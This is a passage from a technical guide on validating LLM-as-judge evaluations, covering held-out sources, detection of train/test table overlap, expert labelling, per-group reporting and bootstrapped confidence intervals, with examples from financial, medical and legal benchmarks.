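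A single held-out source may also be unusually easy or hard, so it helps to rotate which source is held out. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that learns which judges to trust on each item. Its developers trained it on all but one source, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every source. When checking whether summaries agree with the original text, the system did well on three of the four held-out sources but less well on SummEval, which a test on only one of the other three would have missed.

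#### Checking for overlap

Different datasets can contain the same table. Many financial question datasets, for example, draw on the annual reports of the same large companies. GLIDER's training data included examples from FinQA, so a new benchmark built from company reports may contain tables that GLIDER was trained on.

To find tables that appear in both the training and test data, a developer can parse every table, convert the numbers to a common style and compare sets of cells. This can catch a table that is in Markdown in one dataset and HTML in the other, which a search for identical strings would miss. The developer should remove a test table if most of its number and label pairs also occur together in a training table. Company names and years can reveal further matches, such as a sentence in one dataset that describes a table in another.

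A tester can't check whether most commercial models were trained on a particular table, because their developers don't publish the training data. The tester can instead use tables from reports published after the model's release, or write new ones.

#### Getting expert labels

A script can label claims such as "Revenue rose every quarter", but an expert has to judge whether a report mentions the most important risk. At least two experts should label each item without seeing the judge's verdict, and their agreement shows how clear the task is. For *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), a financial benchmark, three professionals with 5 to 10 years of experience reviewed a random 10% of the items from each of 21 tasks. Their average kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.84. These scores measure how well the experts agreed with one another, not how well the judges agreed with them, although the paper presents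 them as validation of its judges.

Experts can also reveal when a judge's errors are all in the same direction. In *ECG-LLM* (2025), a study of language models that answer questions about electrocardiography (recording the heart's electrical activity), an expert agreed with the judge on 80% of a sample of answers. The expert confirmed every answer the judge had accepted, but also accepted nearly half of those it had rejected. This means the judge rejected about 40% of the sample, so it would estimate that about 60% of the answers were correct, compared with about 80% by the expert's assessment.

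*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), a paper on language models in finance, recommends calibrating judges against human-rated examples and having experts check them from time to time. It also recommends sending cases of strong disagreement to an expert instead of averaging the scores.

#### Reporting results by group

An overall average can hide poor accuracy on a small but important group. Suppose 85% of a test set is general prose, and general tables, financial prose and financial tables make up 5% each. With the accuracies from the two-by-two table, the judge would be right 88.6% of the time overall, even though it gets 30% of the financial tables wrong. The report should give each combination of domain, format and scheme its own row, with the number of items and an interval for the accuracy.

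If a judge's measured accuracy is 70%, the 95% confidence interval is about 63–76% with 200 items and 55–82% with 40. The interval is wider when items share a table, because a judge that misreads the table may get all of them wrong. If 200 claims come from only 20 tables and errors within a table are moderately correlated (0.2), the claims provide about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 59–79%.

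The bootstrap takes this into account if it draws whole documents instead of single items. Software randomly picks as many documents as the original set has, allowing repeats, then recalculates the accuracy. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification* (2026) gives bootstrapped intervals for the kappa between three judges and a legal expert, because it had only ten court cases. When the prompt included examples of the expert's assessments, they came from cases other than the one being judged.

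Developers will also want to improve the prompt when they see the results for a weak group. They should do this on a separate development set, because a test set used to choose the prompt is no longer held out.
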